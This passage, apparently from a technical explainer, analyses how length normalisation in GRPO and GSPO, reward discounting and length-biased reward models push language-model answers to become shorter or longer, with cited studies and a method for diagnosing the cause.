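Answers can also change length when γ = 1 and the score is perfectly accurate. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this makes the update for each token weaker in a long response than in a short one.

When the advantage is divided by the answer's length, an advantage of +1 gives each token a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. With an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.001, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

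The tokens' updates add up to the update for the whole response, so dividing the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying the response's advantage by 1/L. A discount instead multiplies the reward before GRPO subtracts the group average, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero stays at zero. The division acts after the subtraction, when the wrong answer's advantage is already negative, so longer wrong answers are penalized less. This encourages longer wrong answers even when the verifier never returns a negative score. If every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the division has no effect, whereas a discount has its strongest effect there.

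*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that many open-source PPO programs also divide the loss by response length. The length preference that λ can create at γ = 1 also depends on this averaging. Dr. GRPO omits both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation.

#### How much the division matters

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tracked the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong ones first shortened and then grew substantially. When they trained only on correct answers, lengths stayed roughly constant. They conclude that the growth comes from sharing the advantage equally among tokens and scaling it by length, not from improved reasoning.

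The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the average length of wrong answers can rise simply because the model has started to solve the easier puzzles. The number of wrong answers fell during training, and those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, which tend to produce longer attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong across six mathematics tests, even when they were well below the length limit.

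*R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using answers to 100 grade-school problems. After 100 training steps with GRPO, correct answers still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong answers had grown from 281 tokens to 295. The increase fits the theory, but so few answers were wrong that a 5% change could easily be chance.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the effect minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update and their opposite pressures roughly balance. They expect it to be stronger in GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With the settings they describe as usual, the clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones. The correct answers then dominate the update, so the division makes responses shorter.

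In one paper, the same vision-language model's responses lengthened when it was trained with GRPO and shortened when it was trained with GSPO, with everything else kept the same. Both algorithms divide by length, so the division alone can't explain the difference. The paper's own algorithm multiplies each response's GSPO loss by the response's length, which cancels the division. Responses then grew faster, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 2.9% higher for one model and 6.9% higher for another. Some of the text the bias had removed was probably useful, at least for these models.

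The training problems also affected response length. Under GSPO, Liu, Yin and colleagues saw responses shrink when they trained on one set of problems and grow when they added harder mathematics. Accuracy may be less sensitive to the division than length is. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones and found the same performance trends with and without the length bias.

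Dividing the loss by response length probably didn't cause the longer chat replies that Li, Lou and colleagues observed. The GRPO objective they give sums the loss over each response's tokens without this division.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer who sees answers getting shorter or longer can start by scoring a fixed set of them twice, once with the γ used in training and once with γ = 1. For example, if a 300-token answer scores 0.6 and an 800-token answer to the same prompt scores 0.8, their discounted values at γ = 0.999 are 0.444 and 0.359, so the short answer ranks first. At γ = 1 the long one does. Only γ has changed, so the discount must have caused the reversal. Ma and colleagues used this method to show that the discount caused the preference for the shortest successful attempts. The method requires no new training, but it shows only which answers the objective favours,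 and training may not have moved the model towards them.

If the ranking at γ = 1 still seems to favour length, the next step is to compare scores for answers of equal quality and different lengths. For mathematics, a developer can repeat the test that Fein and colleagues used, with a concise and a padded version of the same correct solution. A consistent difference in score is an error in the reward model. For open-ended prompts, a person or a model whose own length bias the developer has measured should judge whether the longer version is no better. The developer should compare only answers to the same prompt, because difficult questions may lead to both longer answers and different scores.

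The sign of the reward separates some of the remaining possibilities:

| Cause | Pressure on answers with positive scores | Pressure on answers with negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Discount below one | Shorter | Longer |
| Reward model that overrates length | Longer | Longer |
| Loss divided by response length | Shorter if above the group's average score, longer if below | Shorter if above the group's average score, longer if below |

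When correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, discounting and dividing by length both favour short correct answers and long wrong ones. Scoring wrong answers 0 instead separates the two effects, because discounting then puts no direct pressure on the length of wrong answers, while dividing by length still favours long ones. Reward model scores can also separate them. If a reply scores 3 in a group that averages 4, its score is positive but its advantage is negative, so discounting favours a shorter version and dividing by length favours a longer one.

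Length trends can be misread even after this split. A change in the length of correct answers can carry over to wrong ones, as apparently happened with Phi-4 when a discount shortened both. The set of wrong answers also changes as the policy improves, so a developer should track the same prompts throughout training, including some that the policy never learns to solve. If several causes could still explain a trend, the developer can repeat a short training run with one of them removed, by setting γ to one, leaving out the division or using a corrected reward model.
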